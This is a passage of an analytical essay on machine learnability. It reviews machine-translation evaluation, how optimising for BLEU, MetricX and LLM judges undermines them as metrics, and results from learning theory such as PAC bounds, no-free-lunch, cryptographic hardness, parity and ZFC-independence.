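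Antonio Toral, Sheila Castilho, Ke Hu and Andy Way found a different weakness. About half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which makes it easier to translate back. When Toral and his colleagues used only sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations were rated significantly higher than the machine translations. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine translations than non-experts did.

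Microsoft's claim was true under its own definition, but that definition depended on judges who could not detect many translation errors. This problem has grown as systems have improved. Human evaluation at WMT, an annual conference at which many systems translate the same unseen texts, has often been quick. In 2024, annotators using its standard method spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) gave part of the 2024 English–Russian material to 13 professional translators without time pressure. The translators spent 6.3 minutes per segment and found seven times as many errors, 4.66 instead of 0.65.

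The new judgements also changed the order. The official scores for this sample had put the human translation third of eight, but it narrowly came first when Popov and colleagues averaged the professionals' marks for accuracy and fluency (83.94 against 83.87 for Dubformer's system). When they counted errors by severity, it was third again. They conclude that the best systems may now be more accurate than human translators while still producing less natural Russian. Most of the team works at Yandex, which had a system in the test, but it finished fifth on the averaged marks.

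Machine translation looked stronger still at WMT in 2025, where the organisers deliberately picked harder texts, showed whole documents and hired professional annotators. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the human translation was in the winning group for only six of the 15 language pairs that people evaluated. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. Transcribed speech was the hardest material, probably because of transcription errors, and literature was the easiest. The literature result is weak evidence about the novels Bar-Hillel had in mind, because the English literary text was two chapters of an amateur story, and the organisers had too little literary text to select the harder parts as they did for news, speech and social media.

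In the 2026 evaluation, by contrast, human translation from scratch came first among 44 entries when Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, recomputed the results for the sixteen language pairs in which they had taken part. The ranking is rough, because human translation from scratch was available for only some of those pairs and annotators scored different systems on different selections of text. It also depends on how the scores are averaged. Machine translations that people had corrected came eighth when every segment counted equally and second when every document did. A spoken document was a single segment, while a software document could have dozens, so counting documents equally gives speech far more weight, and the machine translations that Kanojia and colleagues had entered were weakest on speech.

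For major languages and ordinary texts, the best systems are therefore close enough to hired translators that their ranking can depend on the method of evaluation. This is much better than Bar-Hillel thought possible.

### What Landgrebe and Smith got right

In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith argued that systems like the Transformer would stay shallow. They said the Transformer compresses each sentence into a single list of 1,024 numbers and so loses both the relations between its words and its links to the sentences around it.

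This is a fair description of the 2014 system but not of the Transformer, which keeps a separate list of numbers for every token and relates each token to all the others. Landgrebe and Smith were right about the surrounding sentences, because the training data consisted of separate sentence pairs and the system had no way to use what came before. This fault showed up when Läubli's translators read whole documents.

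Their examples don't illustrate it well, however. A reader can tell from the sentence alone that Mehl, which Google Translate rendered as "flour", is a person, because someone gives Mehl an order. The other example comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who in 2018 tried the system on a passage about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". French possessives agree with the thing owned, so Google Translate wrote *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which came back into English as "his car and his car". A human translator would notice that the distinction had been lost and add *à lui* and *à elle* ("his" and "hers"). The sentence itself contains everything she needs to do this, but the system didn't grasp why anyone would write it.

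Systems now translate whole documents, and the sentence-by-sentence limit that Landgrebe and Smith described no longer applies to the best of them, but some of the difficulty remains. Kocmi and colleagues found in 2025 that, in particular language pairs, the best systems still make mistakes in choosing gender and making it agree, and in handling specialised terms and non-standard writing.

Landgrebe and Smith also relied on BLEU. They called the Transformer's scores of 28.4 and 41.8 low, and wrote that an average bilingual speaker would score 75 to 85. They gave no source for this figure, and it is far too high. In the paper that introduced BLEU, Papineni and his colleagues tested a human translator on about 500 sentences of Chinese news. The translator scored 25.7 when measured against two other human translations and 34.7 against four. The scores were this low because people word the same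 sentence differently. A BLEU of 41.8 therefore doesn't show that a translation is poor, though it also doesn't show that the Transformer beat that translator, because the languages and texts were different.

They had a stronger case when they complained that such models need a great deal of data and that a model doesn't detect when it is failing on unfamiliar input. But they also held that it would be very hard for neural networks alone to match qualified people in any language task, and the results from WMT are strong evidence against that.

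### When systems train on the score

A score can stop tracking quality once developers optimize their systems for it. In 2016, after ordinary training, Wu and his colleagues at Google trained their English–French system further with a reward similar to BLEU. Its BLEU score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but its average rating from human judges did not improve, going from 4.46 to 4.44 on a scale from 0 to 6.

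Researchers have since replaced BLEU with neural networks trained to predict human ratings, among them xCOMET and Google's MetricX. Unlike BLEU, these give good paraphrases high scores, but developers can tune their systems to them just as they could to BLEU. A common technique is re-ranking, in which a system generates many candidate translations and submits the one with the highest predicted rating. If the organisers then rank the systems with the same kind of metric, a translation that the metric mistakenly rates highly will count as a good one.

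Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published the automatic results in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* and warned that these might favour systems that re-rank. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in all but one language pair in the automatic results, but fell considerably behind the leaders in the human judgements.

Kanojia and colleagues provide something close to an experiment. For each text, they collected translations from seven families of models and used automatic metrics to pick one. The WMT annotators then scored the chosen translations without knowing how they were produced. Those by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, both general language models, averaged 81.4, within about two points of the six strongest competing systems. Those by the other five families, mostly models built for translation, averaged 65.2, at least 14 points behind all six competitors on the same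 segments. The competitors scored about equally well on both sets of segments, so the second set was no harder. Selecting by metrics had therefore passed over better translations in the pool.

TranslateGemma, a translation model from Google, had the best average MetricX score, but human scores for the selected TranslateGemma translations averaged only 54 out of 100. Google says it trained TranslateGemma partly with rewards from a version of MetricX. Over-tuning would explain the result, but the comparison alone can't show that it is the cause. Across the seven families, MetricX and human scores had almost no rank correlation (0.07).

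In one case, the organisers had asked for a film dialogue in Kazakh, but the candidate with the best score on all three metrics was in fluent Russian. Kanojia and colleagues had to add a separate penalty for answering in the wrong language. Without it, 162 of the 3,277 documents their procedure chose would have been in the wrong language.

Developers now use language models as judges. Cohere says in *North Small Translate* (2026) that it stopped relying on xCOMET and MetricX because they no longer correlate well with human evaluation, and that it now uses GPT-5.6 Sol to grade accuracy and fluency. Figures from the 2026 shared task on evaluation support the move. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan, 2026) lists an average correlation with human judgement of 0.830 for a judge based on Gemini 3.6 Flash, 0.725 for a variant of BLEU and 0.681 for xCOMET. The variant of BLEU, an old word-counting method,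 had overtaken xCOMET, which was designed to replace it. One would expect this if developers had spent years tuning to the newer metrics and ignoring BLEU.

The new judges may lose their value too. Tencent's own judge, TransRubric, averages the marks of two language models, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That model has the best average in Tencent's comparison of general translation, but it drops to fourth when a judge based on a different model marks the same translations. Tencent also intends to use TransRubric to guide the development of its translation models, which is how the earlier metrics lost their value.

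Human judgement is also an unreliable standard. Tencent had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between English and Chinese, and their scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of almost 16 points out of 100. When the annotators chose the better of two translations, their choices matched the verdict experts had derived from the annotators' own scores only 54.7 per cent of the time on average. TransRubric matched it 59.9 per cent of the time. Tencent's team also calls TransRubric far more consistent than people, but the comparison is between ten runs of one program and ten different people, and a program can consistently repeat the same mistake.

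### Languages with little text

The learnability claim is that a model will succeed given enough data, but most of the world's several thousand languages have little. Translation of lower-resource languages has also improved rapidly. Tencent tested its models on translation between Chinese and 64 such languages, in both directions, and the TransRubric score rose from 63.9 for the previous version to 91.5 for the new one. Claude Opus 5.5, a general language model from Anthropic, scored 93.9, almost the same as its score for 33 better-resourced languages.

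These scores may not be reliable. The test sentences have been public since 2022, so models may have been trained on them, and the judges are language models trained on little text in the languages they are judging. TransRubric gives OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 92.1 and the second judge gives it 71.8 for translation between Mandarin and five other languages and dialects of China, including Tibetan and Uyghur. The two judges' scores differ by only about three points for the 33 better-resourced languages.

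*WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) lists some much smaller languages, including Northern Sámi, spoken in the far north of Scandinavia, and Ladin and Ligurian, spoken in northern Italy. Tencent left these three out of its own test. The conference programme, reproduced in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, includes a system for Northern Sámi built from dictionaries and translation rules, so the method IBM set out to replace is still used where there are no parliamentary proceedings to learn from.

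General language models offer another way to deal with the shortage of translated text. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) describes a system for eleven languages that involved no training. For each new sentence, a search program finds similar sentences that have already been translated, and Gemini 2.5 Flash receives these pairs as examples along with the new sentence. One version had the best BLEU score in nine of 19 translation tasks, though by small margins. The system still needs some translated sentences, but far fewer than a network would need to learn the language from scratch.

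### Translation without a loss of its own

The systems of 2014 to 2017 trained on pairs of sentences with a loss that scored the translation. Gemini and GPT learned mainly by predicting text of every kind, and they learned to translate along with many other skills. Their developers don't publish everything they train on, and the later stages may well include translations and ratings of translations. Still, nobody had to design a loss for translation to build the system that won in 2025.

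Much of the recent improvement doesn't come from training for translation either. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a translation, revises it repeatedly, then compares the versions in pairs and chooses the one that wins most often. The system was one of the six strong competitors that Kanojia and colleagues used as a benchmark. In Tencent's test, general models usually score considerably higher when they reason in writing before answering.

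Specialised training still has a practical use. Tencent's largest translation model uses only three billion parameters for each token it produces, and in the company's own test it had the highest average score among models that answer without first reasoning in writing. A small model that translates well is a sensible purchase for a firm that translates millions of messages a day.

The success of general models is mixed evidence for the learnability claim. It supports premise 2, because it means that people don't have to find a separate loss for every task. But these models learned to translate by predicting text because the web is full of translations, bilingual pages and discussions of what foreign words mean. Their success at translation gives no reason to expect that they will also learn tasks that leave few traces in text.

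### Why translation was a favourable case

Bar-Hillel chose translation because it seemed to need everything that machines lacked. In other ways it was unusually easy to learn, because parliaments, courts, publishers and the United Nations have paid people to translate for generations and have kept the translations alongside the originals. Few kinds of skilled work leave such a record. A hospital's archive, for example, records its managers' decisions but not the better ones they could have made.

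Translation is also useful long before it is perfect. When Tencent examined 5,000 real translations by the previous version of its largest model, 56 per cent contained at least one inaccuracy and 21 per cent left something out or added something, yet developers were using that model in products. A tourist or a researcher who wants the gist can tolerate such errors, and someone translating a contract can hire the human editor whom Bar-Hillel thought indispensable. The same average quality is much less useful where one small mistake can cause failure. Tencent gives the example of a computer game, which can crash if a formatting tag in a translated line is damaged.

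In his notes on Cognitive Medium, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen doubts that solving translation would produce general intelligence. He grants that superb translation of a novel would take enormous understanding, such as keeping track of how the author expects readers to react when one character's relationship with another changes. But a program that translated difficult mathematics books perfectly, and so must understand mathematics in some sense, would have no way of using what it knows for anything except translating. No one could ask it a question, and it couldn't prove a theorem. Nielsen argues that any transfer to a second task needs its own demonstration.

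Today's language models can translate a mathematics book and answer questions about it because their training text contained translations, proofs, and questions with their answers, not because learning to translate taught them to answer questions. A model trained only on sentence pairs, like the 2017 Transformer, could only translate. As such systems improved from about 35 to about 42 BLEU, their only contribution toward a machine that proves theorems was the design of the network, which other researchers then trained on other data.

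## What learning theory says about which tasks can be learned

Premise 1 covers every task with a suitable loss, so success at translation or any other single task cannot establish it. Theorists have tried to prove in general terms what a machine can and can't learn from examples. Their results are easy to misread because they answer three separate questions, and premise 1 is true only if the answer to all three is yes. The first is whether a network that does the task exists. The second is whether the available examples are enough to tell that network apart from networks that fail on new cases. The third is whether training can find that network in a feasible amount of time. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide the theory in the same way and call the parts approximation, generalisation and optimisation.

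### A suitable network almost always exists

Around 1989, several mathematicians proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, there is a neural network with a single intermediate layer that stays within that margin of the function across that range. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, gives the popular version, that a network with enough parameters can approximate any function.

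The reason is easy to see with one input. A neuron that turns negative numbers into zero produces a line with one bend, and a sum of such neurons produces a line with many bends. With its bends placed along the curve, such a line can trace how ice cream sales depend on temperature, and more bends give a closer fit.

The same approach becomes infeasible with many inputs. If ten pieces are enough to cover one input, two inputs take about 10 × 10 pieces and a hundred inputs about 10^100. Danhofer and colleagues give the general rule that a network with one intermediate layer may need on the order of ε^(−d) parameters to reach an error of ε on a function of d inputs. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. A suitable network therefore exists in principle, much like a complete table of answers, but may be too large to build.

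The theorem doesn't involve data or training, and it applies equally to tasks that nobody could learn. Erden adds that networks in practice have far more parameters than the task requires, because the extra parameters help gradient descent escape places where small changes no longer lower the loss. Training may therefore never find the smallest network that could do a task.

### How many examples are enough

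Leslie Valiant, whose theorem Sutskever cited, gave the standard definition of learning from examples in 1984. The learner knows that the right rule belongs to some class H of candidates. It receives m random, independent examples from some distribution, each with the right answer, and must produce a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same distribution. An unlucky sample can mislead any learner, so Valiant allows it to fail with a probability of at most δ. If some number m is enough for every rule in H and every distribution, the class is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable. "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. These conditions concern only the data, but Valiant also required the computation to be feasible.

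For a finite class, a short argument gives a sufficient number of examples. A rule that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases agrees with one random example with a probability below 1 − ε. It agrees with all m of them with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

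m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, the learner can choose any rule in the class that fits them all.

Suppose a spam filter receives ten yes-or-no facts about each email, and the true rule is a conjunction, such as "contains a link and comes from an unknown sender". Each fact must be true, must be false or doesn't matter, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 conjunctions. For an error of at most 10 per cent (ε = 0.1) with 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula gives 10 × (10.99 + 3.00), or about 140 examples. The learner can also find the rule quickly, by starting with all twenty possible conditions and crossing out each one that some spam email violates.

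If the rule could instead be any function of the ten facts, there would be 2^1024 possible rules, one for each way to label the 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs. The formula then gives 10 × (709.8 + 3.0), or about 7,100 examples, which is far more than the number of different inputs. It overshoots because it has to hold for every class of rules and every distribution of inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, about 1,650 random examples will cover four fifths of them. A learner can then get the error down to about 10 per cent just by memorising the labels it has seen and tossing a coin for the rest, which gets half of those right.

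The network, the inputs and the required accuracy could be the same in both cases. The assumption that the rule is a conjunction is a strong inductive bias, and it reduces the number from 7,100 to 140.

### No free lunch

Every learner needs a bias toward some functions over others to generalize, and four inputs are enough to prove it. Two yes-or-no facts can occur in four combinations, so there are 16 possible functions that give a yes-or-no answer for each combination. If the learner has seen the right answers for three combinations, exactly two of those functions fit, and they disagree on the fourth.

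| Input | Answer seen | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | not seen | 0 | 1 |

Function A means "exactly one of the two" and function B means "at least one of the two". For the last input, A gives 0 and B gives 1, so either answer the learner chooses is right for one function and wrong for the other. Whatever the first three answers were, they leave two possible functions that disagree on the last input. Averaged over all 16 functions, every learner is therefore right about the unseen input exactly half the time, even one that deliberately chooses the less plausible answer.

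David Wolpert proved the general version in 1996, under the name "no free lunch". A related theorem states that for every learner there is some task at which it fails badly while another learner succeeds. Jesse Dunietz illustrates the problem in *The Fundamental Limits of Machine Learning* (Nautilus, 2016) with a puzzle in which 1 and 4 give 5, 2 and 5 give 12, and 3 and 6 give 21. At least two rules fit all three examples but give different answers for 8 and 11. Multiplying the first number by one more than the second gives 96, while adding both numbers to the previous result gives 40.

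Premise 1 is therefore false if "task" includes every possible function. Take the 4.5 × 10^481 small pictures from the face-spotting problem and label each one by tossing a coin. The task has an exact loss and a limitless supply of examples, but no network will ever do better than chance on pictures it hasn't seen. This refutes very little that anyone believes, since nobody wants a machine for that task. (Some critics also use the theorem against the idea of general intelligence, which is a separate argument about premise 3.)

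### Tasks that hide their own rule

Cryptography provides counterexamples in which the rule is short and regular. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant published the best-known ones in 1989. In the RSA cipher, anyone can encrypt a number with a published key, but only someone with a secret key can decrypt it. The learning task is to tell from an encrypted number whether the original was odd or even. Training examples are easy to generate, because anyone can pick a number, note whether it is odd, and encrypt it. A circuit of modest size with the secret key built in answers correctly every time, so a suitable network exists. But cryptographers had already proved that anyone who can guess this one fact noticeably better than chance can recover the whole number. A successful learner would therefore break the cipher, so if the cipher is secure, no feasible learning method can do the task.

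Danhofer and colleagues cite a more general result, which goes back to Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali in 1986. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), then no learner that runs in feasible time can learn every function that a small circuit computes, whatever form the learner's answer takes.

A task can need few examples and still take too much computation to learn. Suppose a family of scrambling functions has one member for each 128-bit key, so the class has 2^128 members. By the formula, with the same ε and δ as before, only about 920 examples are enough to identify a rule that is right 90 per cent of the time. But if the scrambling is good, no method of finding that rule is much faster than trying the keys one by one, which would take around 10^19 years at a trillion keys a second.

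Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although secure communication on the internet depends on them. If they do exist, premise 1 fails for some tasks that have a good loss, unlimited data and a compact solution. Some of these tasks matter to people, such as intelligence agencies that want to read encrypted messages. But ciphers are designed to be hard to learn, so their difficulty doesn't show that diagnosing a disease or designing a bridge is hard in the same way. Critics who claim to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable need further assumptions to reach that conclusion.

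### Why gradient descent struggles with parity

Theorists study a harder version of the 31-digit parity task that Sutskever failed to train a network on. In their version, only some of the digits count, and the learner has to find out which. With n digits, there are 2^n possible sets of relevant digits. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that has found 14 of 15 relevant digits scores 50 per cent, the same as one that has found none.

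Gradient descent uses examples to estimate which small changes would lower the loss, so it depends on partial credit. For parity, these estimates are almost the same whichever digits count. With n digits, the typical difference shrinks in proportion to 2^(−n/2), which for 30 digits is about one part in 33,000. Random variation between samples hides a difference that small unless the program averages over roughly a billion examples. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) cites several proofs that gradient descent and related methods need a number of steps that grows like 2^n. A larger network doesn't help, because the gradient still contains almost no information about which digits count.

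Parity is easy to learn by solving equations instead of using gradient descent. Each example gives an equation about which digits count, and the elimination method taught in schools can solve these equations, except that 1 + 1 equals 0. About 40 examples are almost certainly enough for the 31-digit problem, and a computer can solve it in a fraction of a second. Parity is therefore evidence against the claim that a large network trained by gradient descent can learn any task, but not against the claim that some machine can learn any given task. If one label in ten is wrong, however, elimination no longer works, and nobody knows a fast method for long strings.

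### A task the axioms of mathematics don't settle

*A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017) describes a task that can't be proved learnable or unlearnable from the usual axioms of mathematics. The 2019 journal version is titled "Learnability can be undecidable".

In this task, called estimating the maximum, an unknown distribution produces points between 0 and 1, concentrated on a list of points that the learner doesn't know. After seeing a sample, the learner must name a finite set that will contain nearly as many future points as any finite set could. If the points were whole numbers, this would be easy. The learner could name every number up to the largest it had seen. That set is finite, and with a large enough sample it would probably contain nearly all future points.

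The method works because each whole number has only finitely many others before it. The real numbers have no such ordering because there are too many of them. A more elaborate method, using two of the points seen instead of one, works for the next larger size of infinity, and each further size requires one more point. So whether any number of points is enough for the real numbers depends on how many sizes of infinity lie between the whole numbers and the reals. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that there are none. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms (ZFC) can neither refute nor prove it. If it is true, the task is learnable, but the axioms also allow so many sizes in between that no number of points is enough.

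Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, prefers the word "independent" to "undecidable" for this situation, because computer scientists use the latter for questions that no program can answer in finite time. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list a question about learning that is undecidable in this sense. No program can determine for every learning algorithm whether it will always underfit a given dataset, meaning that it fails to fit even the training data.

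The setting of estimating the maximum is extremely artificial. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it can handle only finitely many different points, and the difficulty disappears. The definition of learnability also accepts any mathematical rule as a "learner", even if no program could carry it out. When the continuum hypothesis makes the task learnable, the learner relies on an ordering of the real numbers that a computer cannot use.

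R&D World's *Measuring AI's Ability to Learn Is Difficult* (2019), a press release from the University of Waterloo, announced that no exact method can decide whether machine learning will solve a given problem. This claim is much broader than the theorem it reports. Shai Ben-David says in the same release that for yes-or-no questions "we know exactly" what these algorithms can and can't do. He is referring to the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. A finite amount of data is enough to learn the class exactly when this number is finite. The theorem, by Ben-David and his colleagues, shows that no comparable number exists for learning problems in general.

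Theorists have since found more cases. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) describes a class with a VC dimension of just two whose learnability can be independent of the axioms if the learner sees only positive examples. These results matter for the search for a general theory of learning, but they give no reason to doubt that a network can learn to read X-rays.

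### Real tasks are compressible

The no-free-lunch theorem gives every possible function the same weight, and nearly all of those functions look like lists of coin tosses. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data are nothing like this, and they measure the difference by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list itself. Of all strings of a given length, at most about one in 500 million can be shortened by 30 bits or more.

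A trained network can be used to show that a dataset is compressible. If the network gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.9, a suitable code can store that answer in −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits instead of one. If the total saving exceeds the size of the compressed network, the labels cannot be random. Goldblum and colleagues found large savings on image collections and most of the tables they tried.

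Taking compression into account can also lower the estimate of how much data a network needs. The formula above counts every possible setting of the parameters equally. For the same ε and δ as before, it gives about 220 million examples for a network with a million 32-bit parameters, even if the rule the network learns is very simple. Goldblum and colleagues use a bound that favours simple rules. If a trained network compresses to K bits and has seen n examples, its error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate in training by at most √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/2n), with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a million examples and 32 million bits, the bound is 333 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. If the same network compresses to 10,000 bits, the bound is about 6 points.

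Several experiments suggest that neural networks are biased towards simple rules. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of figures, such as records of flight delays, into images for networks designed for vision. The networks still generalised well enough for the bound to account for most of their accuracy. The language model GPT-3 gave much higher probabilities to number sequences with short formulas, and this bias was stronger in larger versions. Even untrained language models with random parameters had the same bias.

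This is a good answer to the no-free-lunch theorem, provided that the data have a short description and new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. But it doesn't answer the argument from ciphers. A scrambling function with a 128-bit key can be described by the key and a page of code, and parity also has a very short description. A short description means that little data is needed to determine the rule, but finding the rule may still take too long.

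### Tasks built from small parts

Tomaso Poggio, who co-wrote *Position*, has long argued that deep networks succeed because real tasks are built out of small parts. Danhofer and colleagues call a function compositionally sparse if it can be built from a moderate number of smaller functions, each of which depends on only a few variables. To recognise a face, for example, a network might combine neighbouring pixels into edges, edges into an eye, and eyes and a mouth into a face. For a function of d inputs and an error of ε, a deep network whose connections follow this structure needs on the order of dε^(−2) parameters instead of ε^(−d). With 100 inputs and an error of 0.1, that is about 10,000 instead of 10^100, ignoring constant factors.

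Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can compute efficiently has this property. Any program with a feasible running time corresponds to a circuit with a feasible number of gates, and these gates are the small parts, since each takes only a few inputs.

*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) offers a counterexample, the path of a mass under the gravity of several others. According to the paper, no "few constituent functions" determine this path. The example fails under the definition in *Position*, because a simulation can compute the path using operations that each involve only a few numbers. It computes the pull between each pair of bodies, adds up the pulls, moves everything a little and repeats. This takes a great many operations, which the definition allows. The suspicion behind the objection, that the property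 explains less than it seems to, is harder to dismiss, because nearly everything worth computing has the property, including the ciphers.

Danhofer and colleagues accept this. Their theorem shows that a network of reasonable size exists, but they state that it doesn't guarantee efficient learning from inputs and outputs alone. Efficient learning also requires that training can find the parts, which some kinds of structure make possible. One example is a staircase function, such as the sum of a term that depends on digit 1, a term for the parity of digits 1 and 2, and a term for the parity of digits 1, 2 and 3. Gradient descent can learn the first term because it correlates with a single digit, and then use that term to find the next. The three-digit parity on its own would have no such first step. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues proved in 2021 that a specially designed network learns staircase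 functions in feasible time if it is trained layer by layer.

This fits Sutskever's explanation that training picks up obvious correlations first and subtler ones later. Premise 1 would hold for most useful tasks if they resembled staircases, but nobody has shown that they do. Danhofer and colleagues say it is still an open question which structures a learner can discover from data, and whether gradient descent can discover them without help from the network's design.

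### Learning from worked steps

Malach avoids the hardness results by changing the training data. In ordinary supervised learning, the learner sees a question and its answer. Malach adds every step of the calculation in between, so that each step becomes a token to predict. He proves that a next-token predictor will learn any function a computer can compute efficiently, given a suitable dataset of these worked examples. This is true even of a linear predictor, which scores each possible next token by a weighted sum of the tokens so far and picks the one with the highest score.

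For example, a learner can compute parity by going through the digits from left to right and writing down, after each one, whether the number of ones so far is odd. Each entry depends on only two bits, the previous entry and the current digit, so the learner has to master a table with four rows instead of a problem with 2^31 possible inputs. A linear predictor can't produce this table in one step, but it can if it first writes an extra token, which is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. It then adds the two bits and subtracts twice the extra token, which gives the right entry in all four cases. Malach's own construction takes fewer steps, and their number grows only logarithmically with the number of digits. Any efficient program breaks down into simple steps of this kind.

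He also tested the idea on multiplying two four-digit numbers. He trained a plain network with 775 million parameters and no attention on the full working for three quarters of all such pairs. It got 96.9 per cent of 1,000 remaining pairs exactly right, while the reported figure for GPT-4, a far larger model, was 5.3 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, since GPT-4 was not built for this one task and the test numbers were the same length as the training numbers. The result does show that a simple network can learn a lot from worked steps.

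The guarantee requires a lower error rate on each step as the calculation gets longer. For a thousand-step calculation to come out right 90 per cent of the time, the proof requires that rate to be at most 0.01 per cent.

But the greatest difficulty is getting the data, because whoever writes out the steps must already know how to do the task. For parity, they need to know which digits count, and for a cipher, they need the secret key, which their worked examples would reveal. Malach acknowledges that such data may be expensive or impossible to obtain, and he proposes measuring the difficulty by "length complexity", the number of intermediate tokens a task requires. He also points out that if some program is capable of general intelligence, a simple next-token predictor could in theory learn it from the right data. That data would be a record of the program's calculations, so somebody would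 need to have the program first.

Danhofer and colleagues suggest that ordinary text contains enough intermediate results to explain some of the reasoning of language models. This is plausible for school algebra, where textbooks show the intermediate steps, but much less so for skills that people can't put into words, such as telling from a patient's face that something is wrong. Training by reward partly makes up for the missing steps, since the model writes its own and training reinforces those that led to a correct answer. Malach's theorem doesn't cover this case, because the model has to come across useful steps before training can reinforce them.

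### Patterns found in nature

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), he conjectured that any pattern nature can generate "can be efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm", meaning one that runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one.

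Hassabis's main example is proteins. A typical protein could take roughly 10^300 shapes, too many for anyone to find the right one by checking them all, but real proteins fold within milliseconds. Something about the physics must lead them to the right shape, and AlphaFold learned enough of it from about 170,000 known structures to predict others to within the width of an atom. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he extends the point to living things that have survived evolution, mountains that have survived weathering, and planets that have settled into lasting orbits. He calls this "survival of the stablest" and argues that whatever has come through such a process has structure that a network can learn.

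The argument is appealing for proteins. A protein that folded unreliably would be useless to the organism, so evolution favours proteins with an easy path to their final shape. An arbitrary chain of amino acids might be much harder to predict. The argument is weaker for nature in general, because a system can last for billions of years and still be difficult to predict from the measurements people can make.

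Hassabis himself mentions possible exceptions. Factorising large numbers may offer no pattern to learn, and chaotic systems may be difficult because small differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements ten times as precise extend the forecast by less than a week. Chaos therefore limits what learning can achieve, but it needn't refute premise 1, because a network could still make the best forecast the measurements allow.

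Hassabis has also become more cautious. In the podcast, he explained that Nobel lectures are supposed to be a little provocative. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) contains a milder version of his claim, that "maybe in the limit" a computer can simulate or learn most natural systems. He adds there that nobody can get around the no-free-lunch theorem, and he suspects that some problems will remain intractable for ordinary computers.

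*Deep learning as program synthesis*, a forum essay from January 2026, bases a similar hope on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the principle that a computer can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. If the thesis is true, a learner that reconstructs programs from observations could eventually predict anything in the physical world. But this may take a very long time, because there are 2^1000 possible programs of 1,000 bits and the thesis gives no quick way to find the right one. Hassabis's conjecture is bolder because it claims that learning can be efficient, though he hasn't yet defined which natural systems it covers, which makes it hard to test.

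The successes he cites are also a selected sample, because DeepMind looks for problems with an enormous number of possible solutions, plenty of data or an accurate simulator, and a clear objective to optimise. Under premise 2, every task can be given such an objective. Protein folding easily meets this requirement because experimenters can measure a protein's true shape and compare it with the prediction. AlphaFold's designers also built knowledge of physics and evolution into the network, so they did not rely on data and size alone.

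## Whether every task has a suitable loss function

Few tasks have an objective as clear as AlphaFold's. Premise 2 requires a comparably clear one for every task, including running a hospital, writing a novel and reforming a country's pensions. Whether that is plausible depends on what "suitable" means, because on one reading the premise is true of every task but is of no use to engineers.

### Two readings of "suitable"

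One could define the loss for running a hospital as 0 when the model makes the decision the best possible manager would make, and 1 when it doesn't. A model with zero loss would run the hospital perfectly. A definition like this works for any task, and Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) grant in *Reward is enough* that a reward chosen for the purpose can, in principle, encode any behaviour. But nobody can compute the hospital loss, because that would require already knowing what the best possible manager would do, which is what the model is supposed to learn.

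The premise that every task has a suitable loss function may well be false if a suitable loss must be one that people can compute. But it is hard to refute, because someone may later find a usable loss for a task that has none now. Few people in 2010 would have guessed that predicting the next word could provide most of the training for a system that holds conversations.

### The reward hypothesis

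Rich Sutton has long defended the reward hypothesis, that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, which the learner receives at each step.

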